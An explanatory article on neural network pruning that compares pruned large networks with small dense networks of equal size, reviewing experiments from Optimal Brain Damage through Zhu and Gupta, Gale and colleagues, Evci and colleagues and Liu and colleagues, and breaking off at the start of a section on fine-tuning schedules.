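# Do networks trained wide and then pruned generalise better than small dense networks? The evidence from pruning

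## What is being compared, and what counts as better generalisation?

Pruning means deleting weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, usually after training has set them. Engineers do it mainly to save memory and computation. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, write that practitioners can often delete 80–90% of the weights without raising the error on new data. The alternative is to train a small network from the start. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the late 1980s, and the answers depend heavily on what they held equal and what they measured.

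A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result and passes the new list on. The length of the new list is the layer's width, counted in neurons, or in channels for the convolutional networks that process images. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the training loss, an average penalty for bad predictions on the training examples. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual check after training, which is to run the network on examples kept out of training. The test error is the share of those examples it gets wrong.

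"Generalisation" can mean a low test error or a small gap between training error and test error. Suppose one network misclassifies none of its training images and 6% of the test images, while another misclassifies 9% and 10%. The first is the better one to use, but its gap is six points and the second's is one. Most pruning papers measure only test error, and Jin and colleagues explicitly define generalisation that way. If both networks fit every training example, both measures rank them the same way. The measures can disagree when pruning damages the fit, because an over-pruned network can have a tiny gap while making many errors on both training and test data.

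Test performance can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla removed a whole layer from a digit-recognition network, halving its 10,000 parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits.

### How pruning works

The basic procedure, little changed since that paper, is to train the network, score every weight, delete the lowest-scoring ones, train again and repeat. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero and holding it there. The easiest score to compute is the weight's absolute value, which is used in magnitude pruning. Le Cun and colleagues preferred to estimate how much the training error would rise if the weight were deleted, which they computed as half the weight's square times the second derivative of the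 error with respect to that weight. On their digit network, this did clearly less damage than deleting by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), called it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair the mistakes of magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning still became popular because it needs little enough computation to be practical for very large networks.

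Software prunes a network by multiplying each weight by one, which keeps it, or zero, which removes it. The list of these ones and zeros is called a mask. Sparsity is the fraction of zeros, so 90% sparsity leaves a tenth of the weights. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, increased sparsity during training, quickly at first, when many weights were redundant, and then more and more slowly.

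Jin and colleagues studied a more expensive version that has become a standard in research:

1. Train the network to completion.
2. Remove a set fraction of the smallest surviving weights.
3. Reset the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to its value at an earlier point in training, a form of what the field calls rewinding.
4. Repeat until the network reaches the desired sparsity.

If each round of pruning removes a fifth of the remaining weights, reaching 90% sparsity takes about ten rounds. Each round includes a nearly full retraining, so the pruned network has had around eleven times as much training as a network trained once, and any advantage it shows could come from the extra training.

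The pruning described so far is unstructured. It removes individual weights wherever they sit and leaves a matrix of the same size with scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels, attention heads (parallel units inside a transformer layer) or layers. This deletes rows and columns from the matrices and leaves a smaller dense network. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) write in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* that structured pruning is the only kind that speeds up a network on any hardware, since scattered zeros need special software or chips. A compromise is to require two of every four consecutive weights to be zero, a pattern that some Nvidia processors can exploit.

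Besides affecting speed, the type of pruning determines whether a network becomes narrower. Liu and Wang (2023), in *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"*, respond to a complaint they say reviewers often make, that a sparse network is just a normal network of reduced width. That is true of structured pruning, which removes neurons or channels, but not of unstructured pruning, which removes individual connections and leaves the width unchanged.

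### Three networks and a control

Zhu and Gupta introduced the terms "large-sparse" and "small-dense", which are still used. A large-sparse network is a large network after pruning has removed most of its weights. A small-dense network is the same size as the large-sparse one, but it is trained from scratch and has no weights removed. The large-dense network is the parent, the large network with all its weights.

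A fourth network serves as a control. It has the same mask as the pruned network (or, after structured pruning, the same smaller architecture) but is trained from new random weights, which is called scratch training. A variant, the basis of the "lottery ticket" experiments, instead resets the surviving weights to the parent's original starting values before training.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
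|---|---|
| Large-sparse and large-dense | What did deleting weights, with the retraining that goes with it, cost or gain? |
| Small-dense and large-dense | Does size help when nobody prunes? |
| Large-sparse and small-dense | For a fixed final size, is it worth training the large network first? |
| Large-sparse and the same mask with new random weights | Do the trained values matter, or is the pattern of connections enough? |
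| The mask with new random weights and small-dense | Does a wide, thinly connected layout help without the parent's weights? |

People often confuse these questions. If a pruned network beats its parent, that is evidence in favour of pruning, but a small dense network might have beaten the parent too. The comparison in the last row is also partly confounded, because the mask came from a trained parent and so carries some information about the data.

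Liu and Wang argue that a pruned network should outperform a small dense one of equal size, because large networks outperform small ones and a good pruning method keeps roughly the large network's accuracy. This argument is sound where both premises hold. At high enough sparsity, however, pruning reduces accuracy, and the pruned network then outperforms the small one only if it loses less accuracy than the large network's original advantage.

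### What can be held equal

"Equal size" usually means an equal number of non-zero weights, but layers with the same count can have very different shapes. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and pruning it to 90% sparsity leaves 100,000. It still has 1,000 neurons, each with 100 incoming connections on average. A square dense layer with the same number of weights has about 316 neurons, each with about 316 incoming connections.

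Matching the networks by storage gives a different answer, because the pruned network must also record where its surviving weights sit. If a layer with a million positions keeps 100,000 weights, a mask with one bit per position takes as much room as another 31,250 weights of 32 bits each, so a dense layer with the same storage is about 362 by 362. With 16-bit weights, the mask takes as much room as 62,500 weights, and the matching dense layer is about 403 by 403. Zhu and Gupta describe their paired networks as having identical memory footprints, but their main tables match the networks by non-zero weights, and they warn that sparse matrices carry a storage overhead.

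Another option is to match the arithmetic needed to run the finished networks. In the example, both layers need 100,000 multiplications per input if the hardware skips zeros. If it cannot, the pruned layer needs the full million. Convolutional networks reuse each weight at many positions in the image, so two such networks with equal weight counts can differ a good deal in arithmetic.

The large network compares worst on the resources needed for training. One training step on the million-weight layer takes about ten times the arithmetic of a step on the 316 by 316 layer. If zeros are not skipped, the ten-round schedule takes roughly 110 times the arithmetic of training the small layer once. Liu and Wang add that any such procedure needs as much peak memory as full dense training. Language models can be compared at equal compute or at equal numbers of training tokens (the word fragments used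 to measure amounts of text). At equal compute, a model with a tenth of the weights can train on about ten times as much text.

None of these is the single correct quantity to match. Matching the number of non-zero weights makes sense for someone who must fit a network onto a phone and has plenty of time to train it, but it is of little use to someone who is paying for the training.

### Why anyone expected pruning to help

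The early pruning papers promised better generalisation as well as smaller networks. Le Cun and colleagues stated as known that "networks with too many weights do not generalize well", and Hassibi and Stork warned of overfitting, the fitting of accidents in the training data, unless somebody removed the excess. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set out the statistics behind this view. Imagine training the same kind of network on many different samples of data. Its expected squared error, beyond the noise that no predictor can remove, splits into two parts:

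expected error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one training sample to the next. A model with too few parameters has high bias. Geman and colleagues attributed high variance to the many parameters a flexible model must estimate from limited data. If so, test error should follow a U shape as a network grows, first falling and then rising, and pruning an oversized network should bring its error back towards the bottom of the U.

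The experiments were consistent with that explanation but tested it only weakly. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 60% of the 2,578 parameters of a digit network and, after retraining, saw almost no change in training or test error. Hassibi and Stork cut a network for NETtalk, a task of turning spelling into speech sounds, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701 on their measure. Both studies compared the pruned network with the larger network it was cut from, and neither included a small network trained from scratch.

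Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), had already compared pruned networks with small ones on toy problems. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons to imitate a simple logic circuit, pruned it to four, and compared it with networks that had four from the start. Over 100 runs, the small network failed to learn the task 17% of the time and the pruned one never failed. On a harder task of memorising random pairs, networks pruned from six neurons to two failed 8.3% of the time on average, against 17% for networks that started with two. Failure meant not fitting the training examples, and the experiment did not measure test error.

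The question of training compute also arose early. Mozer and Smolensky reported that the trimmed network needed 45 passes over the data in total, against 52 for the small network. But a pass with eight hidden neurons takes about twice as much arithmetic as a pass with four, so the first 25 passes at full width already used nearly as much as the small network's whole training.

### Why larger networks can do better

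Three decades later, the U shape turned out to be only part of a longer curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on 4,000 handwritten digits. The networks reached a perfect fit at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or about 50 hidden neurons. Test error peaked around this point, called the interpolation threshold, then fell again in the over-parameterised range, where a network has more weights than it needs to fit the data. Belkin and colleagues named the whole curve double descent.

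Their explanation is that at the threshold there is almost only one way to fit the data, and it may be contorted. With many more parameters, many fits are possible, and training tends to produce a smooth one. In a toy problem with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled size of the fitted coefficients from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve through the points visibly smoother.

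In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of widths in modern architectures, including ResNet-18, a standard image network. The peak was strongest when they deliberately corrupted some training labels. With clean labels, it remained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, but shrank to a plateau on the ten-class CIFAR-10.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the double descent peak is not expected under ordinary regularisation (any device that discourages overfitting, such as stopping training early) and generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The absence of a peak does not support the old advice against large networks, since test loss can still keep falling as networks grow. However, *Investigating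 the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2024) reports that with enough label noise, test loss rises again at large widths, so intermediate widths do best. Double descent is consistent with the bias-variance formula, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, but it contradicts the assumption that variance must keep rising with size.

A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and by Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb, a network needs around 500,000 to fit CIFAR-10. Pruning ResNet-18 to 90% sparsity leaves 1.1 million weights, still above the threshold, where fewer parameters should mean higher test error. Yet moderate pruning of such networks often leaves test error unchanged or lowers it. Jin and colleagues call this a contradiction. They doubted the old explanation, that pruning helps by reducing size, so they tested it directly.

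Part of the conflict is only apparent. The 1989 digit network had 2,578 parameters and was trained on about 9,300 images, so it was far below the interpolation threshold, where the U-shaped account still applies. The double-descent curves for neural networks come from varying the width of dense networks, so they don't show what happens when a network keeps its width but has connections removed.

The other part is whether to count weights at all. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity, and uses an older kind of guarantee in which test error is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the trained network. Wilson reports that larger networks can often be compressed to a smaller size after training than smaller networks can. If that is right, a large network would both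 generalise well and survive heavy pruning when training had found a simple solution. A small network might still fail to find the same solution when trained by itself. Mozer and Smolensky's four-neuron networks were large enough to represent the answer, but training failed to find it in 17% of runs.

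## At equal parameter count, does a pruned large network beat a small dense one?

When researchers match networks by their number of non-zero weights, the pruned large network nearly always has lower test error than the small dense one. Its lead tends to grow as the target size shrinks, until too few connections survive. It is less clear how much of the lead is due to pruning itself, because the small dense networks often had less training and sometimes a weaker training recipe.

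### The gradual schedule and the equal-size results

Several groups had pruned networks heavily with little loss of accuracy, but Zhu and Gupta suspected that those networks had been far too large to begin with. If so, an engineer could build a network with fewer hidden neurons and skip the pruning. Zhu and Gupta compared the two approaches to find out which gives a more accurate network for a device with limited memory, such as a phone.

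Their method removes weights during a single training run. At training step t, the sparsity is

s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f)(1 − (t − t_0)/(nΔt))³

Here s_i is the initial sparsity (usually zero), s_f is the final sparsity, t_0 is the step at which pruning starts, Δt is the number of steps between cuts, and n is the number of cuts. The fraction (t − t_0)/(nΔt) rises from 0 to 1 during pruning. With a target of 90% sparsity, the schedule has removed about 52% of the weights a quarter of the way through, 79% at the halfway point and 89% at three quarters. Each cut removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes within a layer. Training then continues, so the remaining weights can compensate before the next cut.

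Changing Δt between 100 and 1,000 steps made almost no difference. The learning rate mattered more. If it is already very small during pruning, the network cannot recover from the cuts, and if it is still very large, the weights have not settled and the method may remove the wrong ones. Zhu and Gupta observed this recovery in InceptionV3, an image network with 27.1 million weights, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the way to 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy collapsed almost completely and then recovered nearly as fast. Its final accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 78.1% without pruning. At 50% sparsity, pruning lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

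The equal-size test used MobileNet, a compact image network designed for phones. MobileNet has a width setting that scales the number of channels in every layer, which makes it easy to build small dense versions. All the pruned networks below started from the full-width version.

| MobileNet version | Non-zero weights | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, full width | 4.21 million | 70.6% |
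| Dense, three-quarter width | 2.57 million | 68.4% |
| Pruned to 50% sparsity | 2.13 million | 69.5% |
| Dense, half width | 1.32 million | 63.7% |
| Pruned to 75% sparsity | 1.09 million | 67.7% |
| Dense, quarter width | 0.46 million | 50.6% |
| Pruned to 90% sparsity | 0.46 million | 61.8% |
| Pruned to 95% sparsity | 0.25 million | 53.6% |

At 0.46 million weights, the pruned network's accuracy is 11.2 points higher than the small dense network's. (Zhu and Gupta's text gives the gap as 10.2, which does not match their table.) None of the pruned networks matched the full-width parent, but pruning reduced accuracy less than narrowing did.

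The pruned network is also more accurate for its size when storage includes the positions of the remaining weights. With 32-bit weights, the 95% sparse network takes 1.13 megabytes and is three points more accurate than the quarter-width dense network, which takes 1.84 megabytes.

Pruned networks had a larger advantage in language modelling. Zhu and Gupta trained LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and predict the next, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per word (lower is better). Their small, medium and large dense models had 4.6, 19.8 and 66 million weights and reached perplexities of 115.30, 83.37 and 78.45. Pruning the large model to 90% sparsity left 6.6 million weights and a perplexity of 80.24, better than the medium dense model achieved with three times as many weights. In a comparison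 closer to equal size, the medium model pruned to 4.0 million weights reached 83.87, against 115.30 for the small dense model with 4.6 million.

Zhu and Gupta pruned an LSTM system for English-to-German translation from 211 million weights to 33 million. It scored 26.52 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a dense system with 34 million weights scored 23.52. Scores varied a good deal from run to run. Zhu and Gupta tried three pruning variants and reported the one that did best on average, which favours pruning a little.

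### When pruning goes too far

A larger parent does not always give a better pruned network. In the Penn Treebank experiments, the medium model at 85% sparsity had 3.0 million weights and a perplexity of 85.17. The large model at 95% sparsity had slightly more weights, 3.3 million, but a worse perplexity of 87.83. With heavier pruning, the medium model reached 96.30 with 1.0 million weights, while the large one reached 103.20 with 1.7 million. Before pruning, the large model's perplexity was about five points lower than the medium model's, but extreme pruning raised it by far more than that.

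Zhu and Gupta therefore advise starting with a dense network 5 to 10 times the target size rather than the largest one available, assuming the two candidates have similar accuracy before pruning. They add that more tuning might improve the results at 95% sparsity and above, since they reused each dense network's training settings unchanged. Even when heavily pruned, to 1.7 million weights, the large model still beat the small dense model in these tests.

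In other experiments, the small dense network does win once connections become scarce enough. In *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration*, Dey, Huang and colleagues (2018) fixed a sparse pattern of connections before training and kept it throughout. On handwritten digits, they compared networks with three hidden layers and about 11,500 trainable parameters each. A network with 112 neurons per hidden layer and roughly 90% sparsity did significantly better than a fully connected one with 14 neurons per layer. Doubling the width to 224 neurons required 96% sparsity to keep the same parameter count, and accuracy fell. Each neuron in the middle layers then connected to only about six of the 224 neurons in the next layer.

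On Reuters news articles, the ranking reversed at very high sparsity, and smaller, denser networks outperformed larger, sparser ones. A network with 50 hidden neurons classified 89.6% of the articles correctly when fully connected, but about 87% at 80% sparsity, 78% at 90% and roughly 50% at 96%.

Dey and colleagues attribute the reversal to a critical density for each layer. If a layer falls below it, accuracy suffers however many connections the other layers have. The critical density depends on the task, and early layers can be sparser when the inputs contain a lot of redundant information. Accuracy also depends on which layer loses its connections. At 96% overall sparsity on Reuters, keeping the final layer fully connected raised accuracy by around 40 points compared with thinning both layers.

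Because Dey and colleagues fixed these patterns before training, their thresholds may not apply to pruned networks. Pruning chooses connections based on trained weights, so a pruned network might work with fewer connections. Even so, when they compared their fixed patterns with a method that prunes during training, they found no significant loss of accuracy. Other work on networks that are sparse from the start also tends to find that a larger sparse network does better than a small dense one. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this result for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025), however, the advantage at equal parameter count was too small to support a conclusion.

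### Did the small networks get a fair chance?

Zhu and Gupta's pruned networks may have had more training than the small dense networks they were compared with. The method allows pruning to start either after a few passes through the training data or from a fully trained model. In the translation experiment, the dense models trained for 340,000 steps and the pruning schedule ran for 240,000. If pruning started from a fully trained model, the pruned network trained for a total of 580,000 steps, most of them at full or nearly full size.

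The Penn Treebank baseline also looks weak because the medium model, pruned to 0.5 million weights, reached a perplexity of 113.6, slightly better than the small dense model with nine times as many weights. Zhu and Gupta used different training settings for each model size, taken from earlier work, and trained each pruned model with the settings for its original size. They did not report a small dense model trained with the medium model's settings, so some of the 31-point gap at around four million weights could come from the difference in settings.

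In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments with different ways of making networks sparse. They tested ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, and the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models since. On English-to-German translation, where the dense Transformer scored 27.29 BLEU, simple magnitude pruning did better than the more complicated methods at high sparsity. On ImageNet, their best ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity reached 76.52% accuracy, compared with 76.69% for the dense version.

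To reach that near-tie, Gale and colleagues left the first layer dense, limited pruning of the last layer to 80% and trained the pruned network for 1.5 times the parent's standard training time. When they retrained the pruned layouts from new random weights, the resulting networks performed worse, even with twice the training steps. They did not train a small dense network.

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) supplied that baseline. The paper is mainly about a way to keep a network sparse throughout training, but it also reports results for small dense versions of ResNet-50, trained once for the standard time and once for five times as long. The table compares these with the pruning results of Gale and colleagues. The figure in brackets is the arithmetic used in training, as a multiple of that used in one dense training run of the full network.

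| Network | Size matched to 80% sparsity | Size matched to 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 72.1% (0.20) | 68.9% (0.12) |
| Small dense, 5 times the steps | 73.9% (1.01) | 71.3% (0.60) |
| Pruned | 75.6% (0.56) | 73.9% (0.51) |
| Pruned, 1.5 times the steps | 76.5% (0.84) | 75.2% (0.76) |

Training the small networks for longer closed about half of their gap to the ordinary pruned networks. The gap fell from 3.5 points to 1.7 at the size of the 80% sparse network, and from 5.0 to 2.6 at the smaller size. The rest of the gap remained even though training the small networks now took more computation than the ordinary pruning runs.

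The compute figures for pruning assume that the hardware skips zeros during training, which ordinary hardware mostly does not do. Without skipping, an ordinary pruning run takes about as much compute as training the dense parent once. In the 80% comparison, the small dense network also received about that much compute and still trailed by 1.7 points. This is the fairest of these comparisons, and it modestly favours pruning. In the 90% comparison, the small network received only 0.60 of the compute of a dense run, so the same check doesn't work there.

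The two sets of results come from different training setups, but the dense parents differed by only about 0.1 points, so this probably explains little of the gap. The difference in tuning is more worrying. Gale and colleagues searched over when pruning starts, when it ends and how often it happens, as well as over label smoothing, which is used to reduce overfitting. Evci and colleagues trained all their ResNet-50 networks with the same settings. Small networks overfit less, so they may do better with less regularisation, and a search over settings for the small dense ones might have gained them a few tenths of a point or more.

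Results on MobileNet show that training the small dense network too briefly can exaggerate the benefit of pruning. Evci and colleagues trained a small dense MobileNet, matched in parameter count to a 90% sparse one, for five times the usual number of steps. It scored 57.7%, compared with 50.6% for Zhu and Gupta's quarter-width network, which cuts the lead of Zhu and Gupta's pruned network from 11.2 points to 4.1. At 75% sparsity, the lead is 1.7 points. Part of the improvement may come from other changes in the training recipe, since Evci and colleagues' full-size MobileNet also scored higher (72.1% instead of 70.6%). But Zhu and Gupta's pruned network had neither the longer training nor those changes, so 4.1 points could understate the advantage of pruning when both networks get the better training.

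### Holding training time equal

Another way to compare networks fairly is to give each the same training time. Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) did this in *Train Large, Then Compress* with RoBERTa, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They trained versions with 3 to 24 layers and various widths, each for the equivalent of 1,000,000 seconds (about eleven and a half days), so the larger models took fewer training steps.

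They then trained each model further on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and pruned it in stages of 15% up to 90% sparsity. After each stage, they resumed training until the model was back to 99.5% of its original accuracy or had gone through the MNLI data once. A model could reach 45% sparsity with only one or two extra passes over MNLI. At most sizes, measured in non-zero weights, the most accurate model was a heavily pruned large one rather than a smaller one pruned lightly or not at all.

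The large models did better for two reasons. Each training step took longer, but they needed so few steps to reach a given loss that they trained faster overall. They also lost less accuracy when pruned. This might have been because the larger models had more useful training left, so Li and colleagues compressed models from different stages of training, using quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) instead of pruning. Model size had a large effect on how well the models compressed, and training stage had very little.

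Extra depth in the parent network helped more than extra width here. A parent with 24 layers of width 768 beat one with 12 layers of width 1,536 at most of the pruned sizes.

The argument depends on having plenty of data. Li and colleagues trained on about 3.4 billion words, a setting where fitting the data is hard and overfitting is rare. When they cut the text to 5%, the largest models no longer trained faster than the medium ones. At 1%, the largest overfitted and had worse perplexity on new text. A network pruned from such a model would start at a disadvantage, although they did not report pruning results for the reduced data.

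### A better design can beat pruning

Someone who wants a small dense network could choose a different architecture instead of a narrower copy of the parent, but most of the comparisons above leave this option out.

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found that sparse networks tend to beat dense ones with the same number of weights. It also compared published ImageNet results for pruned networks with those of several families of unpruned ones. Pruned networks sometimes beat the networks they were pruned from but "rarely outperform a better architecture", and pruning helped most where the original design was inefficient.

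In some cases, though, an older, larger design can beat a compact one after pruning, at least by weight and operation counts. ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity has about 2.5 million weights and reached 75.2% accuracy with extended training, while the full-width MobileNet, with 4.2 million weights, scored 72.1% in Evci and colleagues' tests. By their count, the pruned ResNet-50 also needs fewer operations per image, about 0.8 billion against 1.1 billion. Blalock and colleagues' plot could not show whether pruning improves the best designs, because EfficientNet, the newest family in it, was too recent for anyone to have published pruned versions. Zhu and Gupta's MobileNet results suggest that pruning can help even in a network built to be small.

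Blalock and colleagues mainly complained that the literature made such questions nearly impossible to answer. The 81 papers used 195 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the most common one appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Published counts of the arithmetic operations in AlexNet, an older image network, ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion for the same task. Changing the details of retraining affected accuracy almost as much as changing the pruning method did.

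Small margins in this field are therefore unreliable. A one-point lead like the one at 50% sparsity in the MobileNet table could come from the training details. Results near the point where accuracy collapses are even less reliable. In Blalock and colleagues' own experiments, one method at one sparsity gave 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another.

### What equal parameter count leaves unequal

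Networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of arithmetic, because a weight in an early convolutional layer is used in more operations per image than one in a late layer. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with 80% of the weights set to zero, using two ways of distributing the zeros across layers. One needed 23% of the dense network's arithmetic to classify an image, and the other needed 42%. Blalock and colleagues found that the more accurate pruning method can depend on whether weights or arithmetic are held fixed. On ResNet-18, removing the smallest weights wherever they were in the network gave higher accuracy than pruning every layer equally at the same number of weights, but lower accuracy at the same amount of arithmetic.

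Unstructured pruning also leaves the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, at the parent's full width. Zhu and Gupta's pruned MobileNet has as many weights as the quarter-width one, but each layer outputs four times as many channels, which a device must hold in memory while the network runs. The pruned network therefore uses more working memory than a dense one with the same parameter count, and the extra channels may account for some of its accuracy.

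Scattered zeros bring little extra speed on graphics processors, but they can make networks run much faster on ordinary processors. Liu and Wang cite DeepSparse, a system that ran a sparse language model ten times faster on Intel chips with less than a 2% drop in accuracy. Removing weights in blocks also helps. In *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* (2018), large sparse speech models produced much better audio than small dense ones with the same number of parameters, and special code for block-shaped sparsity made running time proportional to the parameter count.

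Matching networks by parameter count also doesn't account for the extra computation needed to train the pruned network. A lab that can train the large network could use the same computation to train the small one for longer, as in the ResNet-50 test, or on more data. For language models, *The Journey Matters* (2025) reports that sparse and dense models reach similar losses if they train on the same amount of text and have the same average number of active weights over the run. That average includes the weights that are later pruned, for as long as they were in training.

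## Can the pruned network be trained from scratch to the same accuracy?

After structured pruning, the smaller network can usually be trained from scratch to the same accuracy, or close to it, but after unstructured pruning it cannot on a task as large as ImageNet. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported both results in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, and other researchers soon disputed the one for structured pruning.

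In most of the comparisons above, the small dense network differed from the pruned one in both shape and training. Liu and colleagues kept the shape fixed. They compared training from scratch, with new random weights, to the usual procedure of fine-tuning, which continues training the surviving weights from their trained values.

### Who decides the shape

In some pruning methods, a person chooses the target architecture in advance, for example one with half the channels in every layer. The method picks which channels to delete, but the finished network has the same shape whichever ones it picks. Liu and colleagues call this a predefined target. Other methods rank channels across the whole network and delete the lowest-ranked, so one layer may lose nearly all its channels while another loses none. This kind of target is called automatic, and nobody knows it until the large network has finished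 training. Unstructured pruning also has an automatic target, because the positions of the zeros depend on the trained weights.

Only predefined targets give a clean test of a small dense network, because an engineer could specify the shape and train it without building the large one. With an automatic target, training from scratch shows whether the trained weights are worth keeping, but someone still had to train the large network to find the shape. Even a predefined target may depend on a trained network, since people usually choose how much to remove from each layer by rule of thumb or by experiments that may use one.

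### Two budgets, and the structured results

A small network needs less arithmetic for each epoch (one pass through the training data), so Liu and colleagues trained the small networks from scratch on two budgets. Scratch-E trains for as many epochs as the parent. Scratch-B uses roughly the same compute as the parent, so a network that needs half the arithmetic per image trains for twice as many epochs. On ImageNet they capped Scratch-B at double the parent's epochs, which left heavily pruned networks with much less compute than the parent. Neither budget includes the epochs spent fine-tuning the pruned network, which on ImageNet were 20 after the parent's 90.

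These are some of their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

| Network and what was removed | Target | Parent | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, channels (version A) | Predefined | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| ResNet-34, channels (version B) | Predefined | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| VGG-11, 50% of channels | Automatic | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
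| VGG-16, 60% of single weights | Automatic | 73.37 | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, 60% of single weights | Automatic | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

In the first three rows, the structured ones, scratch training wins at both budgets. The gap is largest for VGG-11, an older image network made of a plain stack of layers. Its Scratch-B version beat the parent by 0.34 points. That suggests training beyond 90 epochs could still improve accuracy, so some of Scratch-B's lead probably comes from extra epochs that the parent never had.

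Liu and colleagues tested six structured methods, and at the larger budget, training from scratch matched or beat fine-tuning in almost every case. It did less well with equal epochs (Scratch-E). For ThiNet, they write that Scratch-E lost only on the most heavily pruned version of VGG-16, but their table shows it losing on all three versions. On the least pruned version, its accuracy was 2.75 points below the parent's, against 1.23 for fine-tuning. The ThiNet comparison is also rough, because ThiNet's developers released their pruned models but not their training setup, so Liu and colleagues compared accuracy drops from two different software frameworks.

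When Liu and colleagues removed 80% of the channels from a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network reached only 74.7% accuracy, while a network of the same shape trained from scratch for an equal number of epochs reached 88.3%. This result looks odd in hindsight. The inherited weights may have trapped the pruned network, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or the fine-tuning may have been incomplete.

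*Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) reports that new random weights did at least as well as inherited ones at every level of pruning, which supports the first reading. But it removed channels at random, which puts the inherited weights at a disadvantage.

### Single weights are harder to replace

On the small CIFAR images, Scratch-B roughly matched unstructured pruning until about 80% sparsity. At 95%, VGG-19 did better from scratch, while a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached 91.6% accuracy from scratch and 92.4% after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, training from scratch fell short at a much lower sparsity. ResNet-50 lost almost no accuracy when pruning removed 60% of its convolutional weights, but a network with the same mask, trained from new random weights, finished 2.4 points lower at equal epochs and 1.2 points lower at the larger budget.

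Liu and colleagues offer possible reasons, including that very sparse networks are hard to train from a random start and that ImageNet is a harder task. Gale and colleagues found a similar shortfall, which widened as sparsity rose from 50% to 98%. They tried four learning-rate schedules for the longer scratch runs on ResNet-50, and none closed the gap. They think scratch training had kept up on CIFAR because the tasks were small and the sparsity mostly low, and they stress that their result covers only unstructured pruning. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Small LLMs*) found a broadly similar split between coarse and fine pruning in language models.

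Zhu and Gupta removed single weights, so their results don't really conflict with Liu and colleagues' main claim, which is about pruning channels and layers.

### Pruning as a search for a good shape

If a pruned network does as well when trained from random weights as it does with its inherited ones, then pruning's contribution must be the network's shape. Liu and colleagues therefore describe automatic pruning as a kind of architecture search, which means finding a good network design automatically. To test this, they trained two sets of pruned networks from scratch. One set had shapes found by Network Slimming, an automatic pruning method, and the other had the same share of channels removed from every layer. On VGG networks, the Network Slimming shapes reached the same accuracy as the uniformly pruned ones with about a fifth of the parameters.

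When the pruning method removed 60% of the channels from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it left layers 2 to 6 almost untouched but cut layer 11 from 512 channels to about 48. Five runs gave nearly the same pattern. Layer widths learned from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also worked well for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. They were sometimes slightly worse than pruning VGG-19 directly, but much better than narrowing every layer uniformly. Someone who copies such a pattern can get most of the benefit of pruning without training a large network.

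In newer designs such as ResNets and DenseNets (where each layer also receives earlier layers' outputs), the shapes found by automatic pruning were not significantly better than uniform ones, and Liu and colleagues found that the two were almost the same. At 60% pruning, a 164-layer ResNet kept 35% of the channels in its first stage and 40% in its last. VGG-16 kept all of the channels in its second stage and 13% in its last. VGG's channels seem to have been poorly balanced across its layers, which pruning could correct. This fits Blalock and colleagues' finding that pruning helps most where the original network is inefficient.

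### The reply: fine-tuning had a poor schedule

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned at a constant learning rate, the lowest used for the parent (0.001 on ImageNet). This was common practice because people assumed that a pruned network is close to a good solution and that large steps would destroy what it had learned.

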